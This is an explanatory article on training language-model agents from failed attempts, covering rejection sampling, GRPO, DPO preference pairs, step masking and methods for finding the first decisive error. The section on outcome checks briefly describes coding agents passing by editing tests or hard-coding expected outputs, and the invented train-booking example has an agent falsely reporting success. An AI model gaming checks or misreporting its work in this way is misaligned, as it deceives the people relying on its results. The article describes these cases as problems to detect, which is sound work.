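# Learning from failed agent attempts by finding the decisive error and training on preference pairs

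## How agents are trained on their own attempts

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by acting, reading the result, and acting again. Its actions may be shell commands, file edits, web searches or mouse clicks. Developers improve such agents largely by having them attempt tasks whose results a computer can check, then adjusting the model based on those attempts. On hard tasks most attempts fail, and developers usually discard the failures and train the model to imitate the successes. Since about 2024 researchers have also tried to learn from the failures. In one family of methods, they look for the first step that caused the attempt to fail, supply a better action for that step, and train the model to prefer it to the original action.

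### The record of an attempt

At each turn the model receives the task and the history so far, writes some reasoning, and issues an action. The environment (a code repository, a website, a desktop computer) executes the action and returns an observation, such as the output of a command or a new screenshot. One action with its reasoning, together with the observation that follows, makes a step, and the full record of the attempt is a trajectory. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, write it as

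$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, o_1, s_2, a_2, o_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T, o_T)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the observation and $T$ is the number of steps. The state $s_t$ consists of the task $q$ and all actions and observations before step $t$, so $s_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each possible action $a$ in state $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training changes.

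A state in this sense contains only what the model is given, which is usually less than the full state of the environment. The computer-use agent in *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), built at the company Meituan, receives the five most recent screenshots and a compressed text history of what came before. The agent in *PRO-CUA* (2026) uses only the latest screenshot. Two moments can therefore look the same to an agent even though a file or setting has changed.

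In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct train that arrives before noon. At step 1 the agent opens the booking site. At step 2 it enters a wrong date, which it corrects at step 3. At step 4 it sorts the results by price. At step 5 it picks a cheap train that requires a change, at step 6 it fills in the passenger details, and at step 7 it pays for a non-refundable ticket. At step 8 it reports success.

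After the agent's last step, an outcome check decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the train booking, a script could compare the ticket with the timetable, and it would return a failure whatever the agent reported. For software tasks, the check is normally a test suite. Xue and colleagues generate each practice task together with a small program that inspects the final state of the computer. For research questions, a language model can compare the agent's answer with a known one, as in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes a web-research agent. Some environments award partial marks, but the typical check returns only 1 for success or 0 for failure.

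The pass-or-fail result can also be wrong. A coding agent may pass by editing the tests or by writing the expected output into the program. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem for Beam, a large model with downloadable weights. To catch such tricks, the developers used a language model as a judge, with instructions to look for them in the final code change of every attempt that passed. An attempt that the judge flagged earned the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length.

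### The stages of training

Developers usually train an agent in stages, starting with imitation and ending with a method that also uses failures. Verma's (2026) practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why*, orders the stages as supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning, but actual pipelines vary. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* follows this order after an extra round of training on single planning and reasoning turns. Xue and colleagues train the agent to imitate demonstrations, then its own successes, and then use preference learning. When training Beam on agent tasks, the Reflection Team skipped preference learning and went from a short imitation phase to a very large reinforcement learning run. The whole campaign produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks.

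Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are successful trajectories from people or from a stronger model (a teacher). Li and colleagues write its loss, the number that training pushes down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the current model assigns to the demonstrated action in the state where the demonstrator took it. The sum runs over the steps of a trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the trajectories in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the demonstrated actions become more probable. For instance, raising the probability of one action from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss for that trajectory by about 1.6. The formula doesn't include the outcome, so training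 treats every action in the dataset as a good one, and the quality of the trained model depends on which trajectories the developers include in $\mathcal{D}$.

In practice an action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and the loss is summed over them. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) masks the tokens of the task description and the observations, which is standard for agents. The model still receives these tokens as input, but they don't count toward the loss. The observations come from the environment, so the agent doesn't need to learn to produce them.

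This first stage can be small. Xue and colleagues use about 1,000 trajectories to teach the agent its available actions and a fixed pattern of reasoning. The Reflection Team similarly uses a short phase to teach the format of conversations and tool calls and some initial habits of reasoning.

### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

Once the model can attempt tasks, it can produce its own training data. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples many attempts at each practice task, runs the outcome check on each, and trains the model on the trajectories that pass, using the same supervised loss as before. *PRO-CUA* calls this method filtered behaviour cloning and describes it as the most prevalent way of training computer-use agents. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for agents in general.

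In *SWE-smith*, for example, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in 128 real Python code repositories and had agents repair them. The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, with at most 75 steps per attempt, and 6,457 attempts (36%) passed the tests. They kept at most three successful attempts per task, because they had found that tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the trained model worse. This left 5,016 attempts. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter open model on them raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, by 33.4 percentage points to 40.2%. Newer agents do far better, but the training procedure is much the same.

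When a model trains only on its own attempts, without a teacher, RFT can only strengthen what the model already manages some of the time. Xue and colleagues try to get more out of RFT by having the agent make more attempts at tasks where it is unreliable and fewer at tasks it has mastered. They also have a judge mark redundant steps in the successful trajectories so that the loss skips them. Even so, they describe RFT as consolidating what the agent can do without explicitly correcting its mistakes.

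### What the filter discards

RFT wastes more attempts when tasks are harder. Slinko and colleagues report that 61% of the roughly 25,000 trajectories in the dataset that Yang and colleagues released ended without a working repair. RFT discards all of these, though each took as much compute to produce as a successful run of the same length. Adding them unfiltered to the imitation data doesn't solve the problem, because the model then learns to copy their mistakes.

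The overall share understates the problem because the failures cluster on particular tasks. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in a large collection and almost always failed about 18%. RFT collects many near-copies of things the model already knows from the easy problems, and almost nothing from the hard ones.

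Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured the resulting imbalance in a small controlled experiment with a counting task that has one correct integer answer. The 100 training prompts were split almost evenly between easy, medium and hard, and the model answered each one 192 times. Removing incorrect and duplicate answers left 7,961 of the 19,200. Only 595 of these came from the 34 hard prompts, fewer than one in ten of the answers sampled for those prompts, and the model never answered five prompts correctly. After training on the kept answers, accuracy on hard test problems was 23% to 30%, about the same as or lower than the 29% before training. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts, which also uses the failed answers, raised it to between 41% and 58%.

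The failures account for only part of that difference. Reinforcement learning also drew fresh samples from the improving model throughout, and when Chaudhry gave RFT three rounds of fresh sampling on a subset of the prompts, this closed about 30% of the gap in overall accuracy. The task has no tools or environment, so the size of the effect may be different for agents, but the skew towards easy prompts should still appear because the filter itself causes it.

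### One verdict for many steps

To use a failed attempt, a training method has to turn its single 0 into some instruction about the individual actions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. What one would like to know for each step is its advantage,

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

where $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected outcome if the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then carries on as usual, and $V(s_t)$ is the expected outcome from that state before the agent has chosen. With a 0/1 outcome both are probabilities of success. A negative advantage means that the action made success less likely than the agent's average choice at that point would have. A single trajectory reveals neither quantity, since it shows one action per state and one result at the end.

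Online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new attempts while it trains, commonly uses a rough substitute. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that Chaudhry tested and that Beam's training was modelled on, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent tries the train booking eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. GRPO applies the attempt's score to every token in it. In the failed booking, correcting the date at step 3 and paying at step 7 both receive −0.6.

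Some of this error averages out over many attempts, because actions that usually accompany success collect more positive scores than negative ones. The averaging works less well as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up that averages about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a failed run of that length, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it. RFT has a similar weakness, since it rewards every mistake in an attempt that succeeded anyway.

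Like RFT, GRPO wastes some failed attempts. If all the attempts in a group fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The Reflection Team therefore removed tasks on which all or nearly all attempts failed, and tasks on which nearly all succeeded.

### Learning from a comparison

Preference learning replaces the score with a comparison between two continuations, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for human judgements of written answers. They start from the goal of earning a high reward $r(x,y)$ for a continuation $y$ of a context $x$ without moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For the policy $\pi$ that best meets this goal,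 the reward satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the goal penalises distance from the reference model. $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible continuations, far too many to compute. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the probability of preferring one continuation to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both continuations follow the same context, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model. Let $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for the change in a continuation's log-probability since training began. The loss is then

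$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen continuation, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages over the pairs in the dataset. The term $h_\theta(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the chosen continuation has become, and $h_\theta(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected one. The loss depends on the difference between these terms, multiplied by $\beta$. The function $\sigma$ maps this scaled difference to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's probability of ranking the pair correctly. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both terms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the chosen continuation then gains 2 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 3, with $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled difference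 is 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47.

Each training update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The update is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order and shrinks once the model ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

Applying DPO to an agent requires deciding what $x$ and $y$ stand for. Song and colleagues, who were early in doing this, let $x$ be the task and $y$ a whole trajectory, and paired an expert's success with the agent's own failure. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* also pairs whole trajectories, chosen mainly by whether the final answer is correct. This makes use of failures, but the loss applies to every step at once, so the sound actions in the rejected trajectory lose probability along with the bad ones. Li and colleagues and Xue and colleagues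 instead let $x$ be the state at one step and $y$ a single action with its reasoning, so the loss applies only to that decision and not to the rest of the failed attempt. Because the loss does not identify which decision to correct, whoever builds the pair has to pick the step beforehand, from the eight in the train booking or the 64 in an average software run.

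## What a failed attempt contains and why copying it does harm

Most steps in a failed attempt are usually sound. Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains Research read 20 failed attempts to repair software and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. In the other steps, the agent explored the repository, read relevant files, wrote test scripts or did something harmless. A model that imitates the whole attempt learns the mistakes along with the useful behaviour. Methods for using failures differ mainly in how they try to separate the two.

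### What a model learns by copying failures

A student model, which learns from a teacher's attempts, picks up the teacher's flaws along with its skills. Ma, Chen and colleagues, in *From Patches to Trajectories*, list unsupported leaps and redundant loops among the habits that coding agents inherit this way.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, measured the copying directly. They had GPT-3.5 solve school mathematics problems with a calculator tool, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, on the attempts. About 4% of the actions in the 2,000 successful attempts were faulty tool calls, and adding 10,000 failed attempts raised the share to about 15%. Llama-2-7B made faulty calls 3.6% of the time when trained on the successes alone and 10.5% of the time when trained on the mixture. But it also solved more of the test problems when trained on the mixture, 44%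 against 36%, because it learned better reasoning from the same attempts, and on these problems that mattered more than the faulty calls.

On harder tasks, adding failed attempts to successful ones can lower the model's score. Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, on attempts from the SWE-smith dataset and ran each resulting model seven times on SWE-bench Verified. Before this fine-tuning, the model solved 7.0% of the tasks. After training on only 5,000 failed attempts, it solved 28.5%, averaged over three training runs. Training on 5,000 successful attempts gave 30.9%. Training on all 10,000 gave 28.5%, so adding the failures lowered the score by 2.4 points, to the level reached with failures alone.

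Slinko and colleagues attribute these numbers to two separate effects of imitating a teacher. The student picks up the teacher's general skill at reasoning, reading tasks and using tools, which is present in every attempt. It also learns which courses of action solve a task, but only from successful attempts. On this account, the student still gains general skill from a strong teacher's failed attempts.

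An agent that trains on its own failures has no such teacher, so it has much less to gain from imitation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 10,000 failures from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size as the student. Average accuracy over four mathematics test sets fell from 55.9% to 52.7% when the training data included 2,000 successes, and from 64.2% to 58.0% when it included 5,000. Failures from GPT-3.5 had raised accuracy in both cases. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reviews several later results on reasoning tasks that also tie the value of wrong answers to their quality, including a finding that models learn more from near misses than from random errors.

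The effect of training on failed attempts also depends on the student's capacity. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained two students on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at command-line tasks. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 16.1% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The 8-billion-parameter student reached only 3.5%, compared with 10.5% after training on 8,100 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2. Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute the larger student's result to DeepSeek's routine of inspecting files before changing them and checking the effect afterwards, which appears as often in its failed attempts as in its successful ones.

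### Leaving the harmful steps out of the loss

Slinko and colleagues try to keep the benefit of failures and remove the harm with a method they call Step Rejection Fine-Tuning (SRFT). A judge, which they call the critic, reads each failed attempt and labels every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then uses the ordinary imitation loss with a weight on each step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SRFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

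The index $i$ runs over attempts and $t$ over steps. The weight $w_{i,t}$ is 0 for harmful steps in failed attempts and 1 for all other steps, including every step of a successful attempt. Developers already mask observations, and this weighting masks harmful steps in the same way, so they stay in the history but don't count toward the loss.

Slinko and colleagues considered two alternatives to masking. Cutting the attempt off at the first mistake would discard the sound steps that come later. Deleting the mistakes and joining the remaining steps would create histories that never happened, such as one in which the agent repairs a file it never broke. Masking keeps the real history, and if the agent notices its error and recovers, the student learns the recovery. In the train booking, the mask would cover the wrong date at step 2 and leave the correction at step 3 in the loss.

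The critic was Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted to imagine the shortest correct solution and compare each step of the attempt with it. It labeled each whole attempt in one call, so 5,000 attempts cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

| Training data | Tasks solved, average of runs (%) | Tasks solved in at least one of seven runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0 | not reported |
| Failures | 28.5 | 42.3 |
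| Successes and failures | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| Successes and failures, both masked | 29.4 | 41.2 |
| Failures, masked | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| Successes (RFT) | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| Successes, and failures masked (SRFT) | 32.2 | 45.8 |

SRFT beats RFT by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), a modest gain for twice as many training attempts. The interval may be too narrow, because the main comparison appears to rest on one training run per method, and Slinko and colleagues found that two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. Slinko and colleagues repeated the training for the two failures-only rows, three times without the mask and twice with it. Masking still helped by 1.1 points (interval 0.4 to 1.8), which is better evidence that the mask has an effect.

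However, the SRFT and RFT models solved the same share of tasks at least once in seven tries (last column of the table). The masked failures seem to have made the student more consistent on tasks within its ability, without enabling it to solve more tasks.

### How much the critic misses

SRFT works despite an inaccurate critic. Slinko and colleagues labelled 444 steps from 20 attempts by hand and compared the critic's labels with their own. The critic labelled only 28% of the steps they considered harmful as harmful. Of the steps it labelled harmful, they had labelled 60% the same way. Across all three labels, the critic matched them on 59% of steps.

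In the training data, the critic marked 7.1% of the steps in failed attempts as harmful, far below the upper figure of 24% from the manual reading. If the 24% figure and the 28% catch rate held for the whole training set, about one in six steps in the failed attempts would be a mistake that the student still learned to imitate. The labels carry some information, because the critic marked fewer steps (4.1%) in successful attempts without being told which had succeeded. A more accurate critic might well produce a gain larger than 1.3 points, but Slinko and colleagues didn't compare critics.

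Masking the successful attempts as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, below plain RFT. The drop is more than twice the typical gap between training seeds, so it is probably real, though it is surprisingly large for a mask that covers about 4% of the steps in those attempts. False alarms may partly explain it, because successful attempts contain fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the steps the critic flags there is likely to be sound, and masking sound steps can hurt training. Yang, Tao and colleagues measured this effect in their terminal experiments. Masking random turns, which reduced the average number of turns in the loss from 7.3 to 6.5 per attempt, lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 20.6% to 19.1%. Masking the same number of turns in which the teacher inspected files relevant to its next action lowered it to 17.2%.

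Masks on successful attempts can help when the signal behind them is more reliable. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masks steps that caused an execution error, such as an invalid tool call, so no judge has to decide which steps are harmful. Together with a schedule that moves from easy to hard tasks, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 48.8% to 52.6% on SWE-bench Verified. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the agent model ROME, uses the same rule. An error message identifies a malformed command with near certainty, but the rule misses steps that run without error and do the wrong thing, such as editing the wrong function, and it would have masked nothing in the train booking, where every click worked.

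Neither kind of mask provides an example of what the student should have done. When the agent picks a train with a change, SRFT at best stops training the student to make that choice, so its probability stays roughly the same. Making the choice less likely requires a loss that penalizes it, and the student also needs an example of the right action to become more likely to take it.

### Selecting, marking and rewriting failures

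Several methods use failures without labelling every step. One is to keep only failures that made partial progress. Tao and colleagues added about 4,000 attempts in which the agent had found the right file but failed to repair it, and the score rose by 1.2 points from 41.0%. When Slinko and colleagues added unmasked failures without such a filter, performance fell. The choice of failures may explain some of the difference, although the two experiments also used different teachers and students.

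A more active way to find the useful part is to start the student partway through an expert model's failed attempt. If the student then completes the task, the expert's actions up to that point had left the task solvable, and the student can imitate them along with its own successful ending. The student also gets to practise later parts of tasks that it could not have reached on its own. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this approach achieved a win rate of 62%, against 53.6% for RFT. It requires many extra runs and an environment that the developers can restore to an earlier state.

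#### Telling the model which attempts failed

Wang and colleagues left the attempts unchanged and altered the prompt. In their negative-aware training, each successful attempt follows a request to answer the question correctly, and each failed attempt follows a request to answer it incorrectly. They train on both with the ordinary imitation loss. After training, the developers always ask for a correct answer, so the model should use what it learned from the failures while avoiding the behaviour it associates with the other prompt.

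The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 55.9% accuracy when trained on 2,000 successes alone, 63.4% when 10,000 unmarked failures were added, and 64.6% when those failures were marked. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the failures, and marking them added about a point. Marking also cut faulty tool calls from 10.5% to 7.9%, still about twice the rate of the student trained only on successes. In *NAT*, a later version of the work with a different training set-up, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern, with averages of 51.0%, 54.9% and 55.9%.

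The wording of the mark made almost no difference. Two random strings averaged 64.0%, against 63.6% for "correct" and "incorrect". Evidently the label only has to separate the two groups, and the model doesn't use its meaning to work out what went wrong. The benefit also shrank when successes were plentiful. A 13-billion-parameter student with 5,000 successes gained only half a point from marked failures, and unmarked failures made it worse. These attempts were only three or four turns long, so a label on the whole attempt covered few actions besides the mistake. In a 64-turn run, the same label would cover dozens of sound actions.

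*FC-SWE* (2026) trains coding agents by reinforcement learning, with the failure in the model's input instead of its target. After an agent fails a task, it gets a second attempt and can see its failed patch, the test feedback and the earlier history. The trained agent solved 41.7% of test tasks at the first attempt and repaired 19.0% of its failures at the second. When the developers withheld the failed attempt during training, the figures were 40.4% and 12.6%. Seeing failed attempts in training therefore mainly helped the agent repair failures it could see, and improved its first attempts only slightly. Another variant gave the failed first attempt full reward whenever the second succeeded. Rewarding failures this way did harm, as the agent's success rate fell partway through training before it recovered.

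#### Rewriting the goal

A failed attempt at one task can be a correct demonstration of another. This idea, known as hindsight experience replay, comes from earlier work on robots, and *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. In the train booking, the agent booked a cheap train with one change instead of the cheapest direct train. The same eight steps would be a success if the request were "book me a cheap train on this date, a change is fine".

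Ding's procedure first classifies each failure and drops attempts with severe flaws, such as invented observations. It then extracts what the agent achieved, using the environment's observations as evidence. One language model writes a new request that the attempt satisfies, and a second, independently trained model must confirm the match. Of 3,000 failed attempts on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, 2,144 passed, for about $3 in total. Human annotators judged 97% of a sample of the accepted requests to be valid.

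Ding compared several uses of these attempts on 200 held-out tasks. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.2%. Training it to imitate the raw failures raised this to 13.9%, or 14.5% with a note that the attempt had failed. Imitating 500 successes raised it to 17.8%, and goal rewriting raised it to 26.5%. Part of the gain from goal rewriting doesn't depend on finding the right goal, since pairing the attempts with random requests still reached 20.4%.

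Some of the improvement also comes from a preference step, without which the score was 24.0%. Each preference pair contains the same attempt twice, under the new request on the chosen side and under the original request on the rejected side. The standard derivation of DPO doesn't cover such pairs, because the two contexts differ and the $Z(x)$ terms no longer cancel. The loss may still teach the model to connect an attempt with a request that it satisfies, but the scaled log-probability difference no longer represents a difference in reward.

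Goal rewriting is most useful when the agent did coherent work but missed a condition or ran out of steps. On WebArena, rewriting the goals of incomplete attempts gave a gain of 11 points, while doing so for attempts that ended in tool errors gave 2, because a crashed attempt contains little that a new request could describe. Goal rewriting also doesn't teach the student how to do the original task. If the agent was asked for a direct train and booked one with a change, the student gets a good example of booking a train with a change but doesn't learn how to find the direct one.

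### Contrasting a whole failure with a whole success

Preference learning does push against the failed behaviour. Song and colleagues call their method of pairing whole attempts exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on expert demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt each training task once, and compare its reward with the expert's.
3. Where the rewards differ, make a pair with the higher-scoring attempt (normally the expert's) as chosen and the other as rejected. Discard the task if both succeeded.
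4. Train on the pairs with DPO, using the model from the start of the round as the frozen reference, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

Song and colleagues ran two rounds of ETO each on WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and one round on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. It improved on imitation in all three, although further rounds made the agents worse.

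The procedure needs no judge and no step labels, and the gradient of its loss shows how evenly the blame falls on the steps of the failure. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its log-probability is a sum over steps. If $e_w$ is the chosen attempt with $n$ steps and $e_l$ is the rejected one with $m$ steps, the gradient of the DPO loss for the pair is

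$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta c\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)\right]$$

where $c = \sigma\big(-\beta[h_\theta(e_w)-h_\theta(e_l)]\big)$ is a single number for the whole pair. Every action in the rejected attempt therefore has the same coefficient, $\beta c$.

If a failed attempt has 25 steps and only one is wrong, the loss pushes down the log-probability of all 25 actions with equal weight. Lowering the wrong action's log-probability by 2.4 has the same effect on the loss as lowering that of each sound action by 0.1, because both reduce the summed log-probability by 2.4. The second change would leave the agent just as likely to make its mistake and slightly less likely to take each of the sound actions.

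Training on the chosen attempt undoes some of this damage. If the expert also lists the directory and runs the tests, the first sum raises the probability of those actions while the second lowers it, and the two effects partly offset each other through the model's shared weights. Over many pairs, the increases and decreases should roughly cancel for actions common to successes and failures. The offset is weakest for sound actions that appear mostly in failures, such as careful debugging on hard tasks that the expert solved directly.

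#### What a shared beginning cancels

The offset is exact only where the two attempts are identical. If both begin with the same $k$ actions and receive the same observations, the first $k$ terms of the two sums are equal and cancel in the difference. Neither the loss nor its gradient depends on those steps, so the pair gives the model no signal to make those actions more or less likely. Sound early steps that both attempts share are therefore not penalized, but the model also learns nothing from a shared mistake, such as a wrong date that both attempts entered and corrected.

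After the attempts diverge, their loss terms no longer cancel exactly, even when the agent issues the same command in both, because the two states contain different histories. Suppose a successful booking shared steps 1 to 4 with the failed one, then chose a direct train at step 5. The loss would correctly penalise the failed attempt's choice at step 5, but it would also penalise filling in the passenger details at step 6, even though that was the right action on that page. It would reward step 6 in the successful attempt, but from a slightly different state.

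The two attempts also tend to diverge long before the mistake. Each step includes written reasoning, and a single different word there changes every later state. ETO pairs an expert's attempt with the student's, so the two texts will rarely match beyond the task description, and training can also penalize almost all the sound steps before the error. Pairs of single actions from the same state avoid this problem because both actions share the whole history.

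Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats the agent as wrong from the beginning, whereas real agents often go wrong at some intermediate step. They suggest having GPT-4 find the bad action and collecting an expert continuation from there. They also tried training on pairs of single actions. They followed the expert's attempt up to a given step, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With the training settings that had worked for whole attempts, the agent's average reward on WebShop fell from 63.1 to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a stronger pull towards the reference model brought it back to 62.8, no better than before the preference training. Song and colleagues suspect that the final reward was too inaccurate a measure of a single action, which would have left many pairs with the wrong action marked as the mistake.

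## What counts as the decisive error, and how well models find it by reading

Developers who build a preference pair from a failed attempt usually target the first decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The cheapest way to find it is to have a language model read the attempt and pick the step. On short attempts, the best models now pick the same step as human annotators about half the time. On long attempts, the best published agreement rates are between 17% and 39%. Some of the disagreement arises because the definition can allow more than one reasonable answer.

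### A counterfactual test

The usual definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed attempts by systems in which several agents share a task. Start from a failed trajectory $\tau$ and take a mistake at step $t$. Keep every step before $t$, replace the action $a_t$ with a correct one, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$, and let $R$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mistake is decisive if

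$$R(\tau) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad R(\tau^{(t)}) = 1$$

An attempt can contain several decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the cause of the failure:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : a_t \text{ is a mistake and } R(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}$$

Without the condition that $a_t$ is a mistake, a sensible action could count as a decisive error. In the train booking, sorting the results by price at step 4 was sensible, but the booking would have succeeded if the agent had filtered for direct trains instead and then done everything right.

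Repaired mistakes call for another condition. At step 2 the agent entered a wrong date. With the right date and no later mistakes, the booking would have succeeded, so the formula, taken literally, makes step 2 decisive. Yet the agent corrected the date at step 3, and the slip had no effect on the ticket. Annotators leave such steps out. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, told theirs not to choose mistakes that the agent later corrects or that never affect the outcome. With both conditions in place, the steps of the train booking get these labels:

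| Step | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the booking site | Sound |
| 2 | Enters a wrong date | Local error, repaired at step 3 |
| 3 | Corrects the date | Sound |
| 4 | Sorts the results by price | Sound |
| 5 | Picks a train that requires a change | First decisive error |
| 6 | Fills in the passenger details | Sound on that page, but carries the error forward |
| 7 | Pays for the non-refundable ticket | Decisive error |
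| 8 | Reports success | Symptom |

Step 7 is decisive because the agent could still have checked the ticket against the request and gone back to the list. By step 8 it was too late, and although the report was false, an honest one would not have changed the ticket.

### Who continues after the correction

This definition assumes that everything after the correction goes right. The agent that made the attempt might well have gone wrong again, so the location of the decisive error can depend on whether we imagine that agent or an error-free one continuing.

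A perfect agent could take over after step 5, notice the change of trains, go back and book the direct one. Its chance of success stays at 1 until the payment at step 7 and then drops to 0. Suppose the actual agent has a 25% chance of buying the right ticket when it reaches the list of trains, because it often overlooks the word "direct". Once it has picked the wrong train, its chance is only 2% because it rarely goes back. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is then $0.02 - 0.25 = -0.23$ for the choice at step 5 and $0 - 0.02 = -0.02$ for the payment. For the perfect agent, these advantages are 0 and −1.

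Zhang and colleagues' definition combines the two views. The failure is what happened when the actual agent continued after the mistake, and the success is what would happen if a perfect agent continued after the correction. Steps 5 and 7 therefore both pass the test, and the repaired date would too. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which introduces a diagnostic tool called AgentRx, instead aims to identify the moment when an attempt becomes unrecoverable, which in the train booking is the payment.

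For training, the actual agent's chances of success matter more, since the trained agent will have to finish the task itself. But the test then gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If the agent had gone back to the list at step 7 instead of paying, it would have faced the same choice of trains, perhaps with the same 25% chance of success. Entering the right date at step 2 would also have given it a 25% chance, which it had anyway after fixing the mistake itself.

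In real attempts, these points can be far apart. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks, with a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. Agents often had little time to repair the error. Within a single attempt, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, though in 44% of attempts it was three or more. Zhao and colleagues judged recoverability by what the agent did, so a better agent might have rescued some attempts after that point.

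At step 2 of one of these attempts, the agent tried to enter the folder of a code repository. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. A judge that picked the step with the first error message would have placed the decisive error 21 steps too late.

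### Failures with no single decisive step

Some failures come from several mistakes together. Suppose that the agent had also misspelled the passenger's name at step 6, as it usually does. Correcting step 5 alone would then still lead to an unusable ticket in most cases. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, therefore look for the smallest set of steps whose joint correction would be enough:

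$$S^* \in \arg\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\tau^{(S)}) = 1$$

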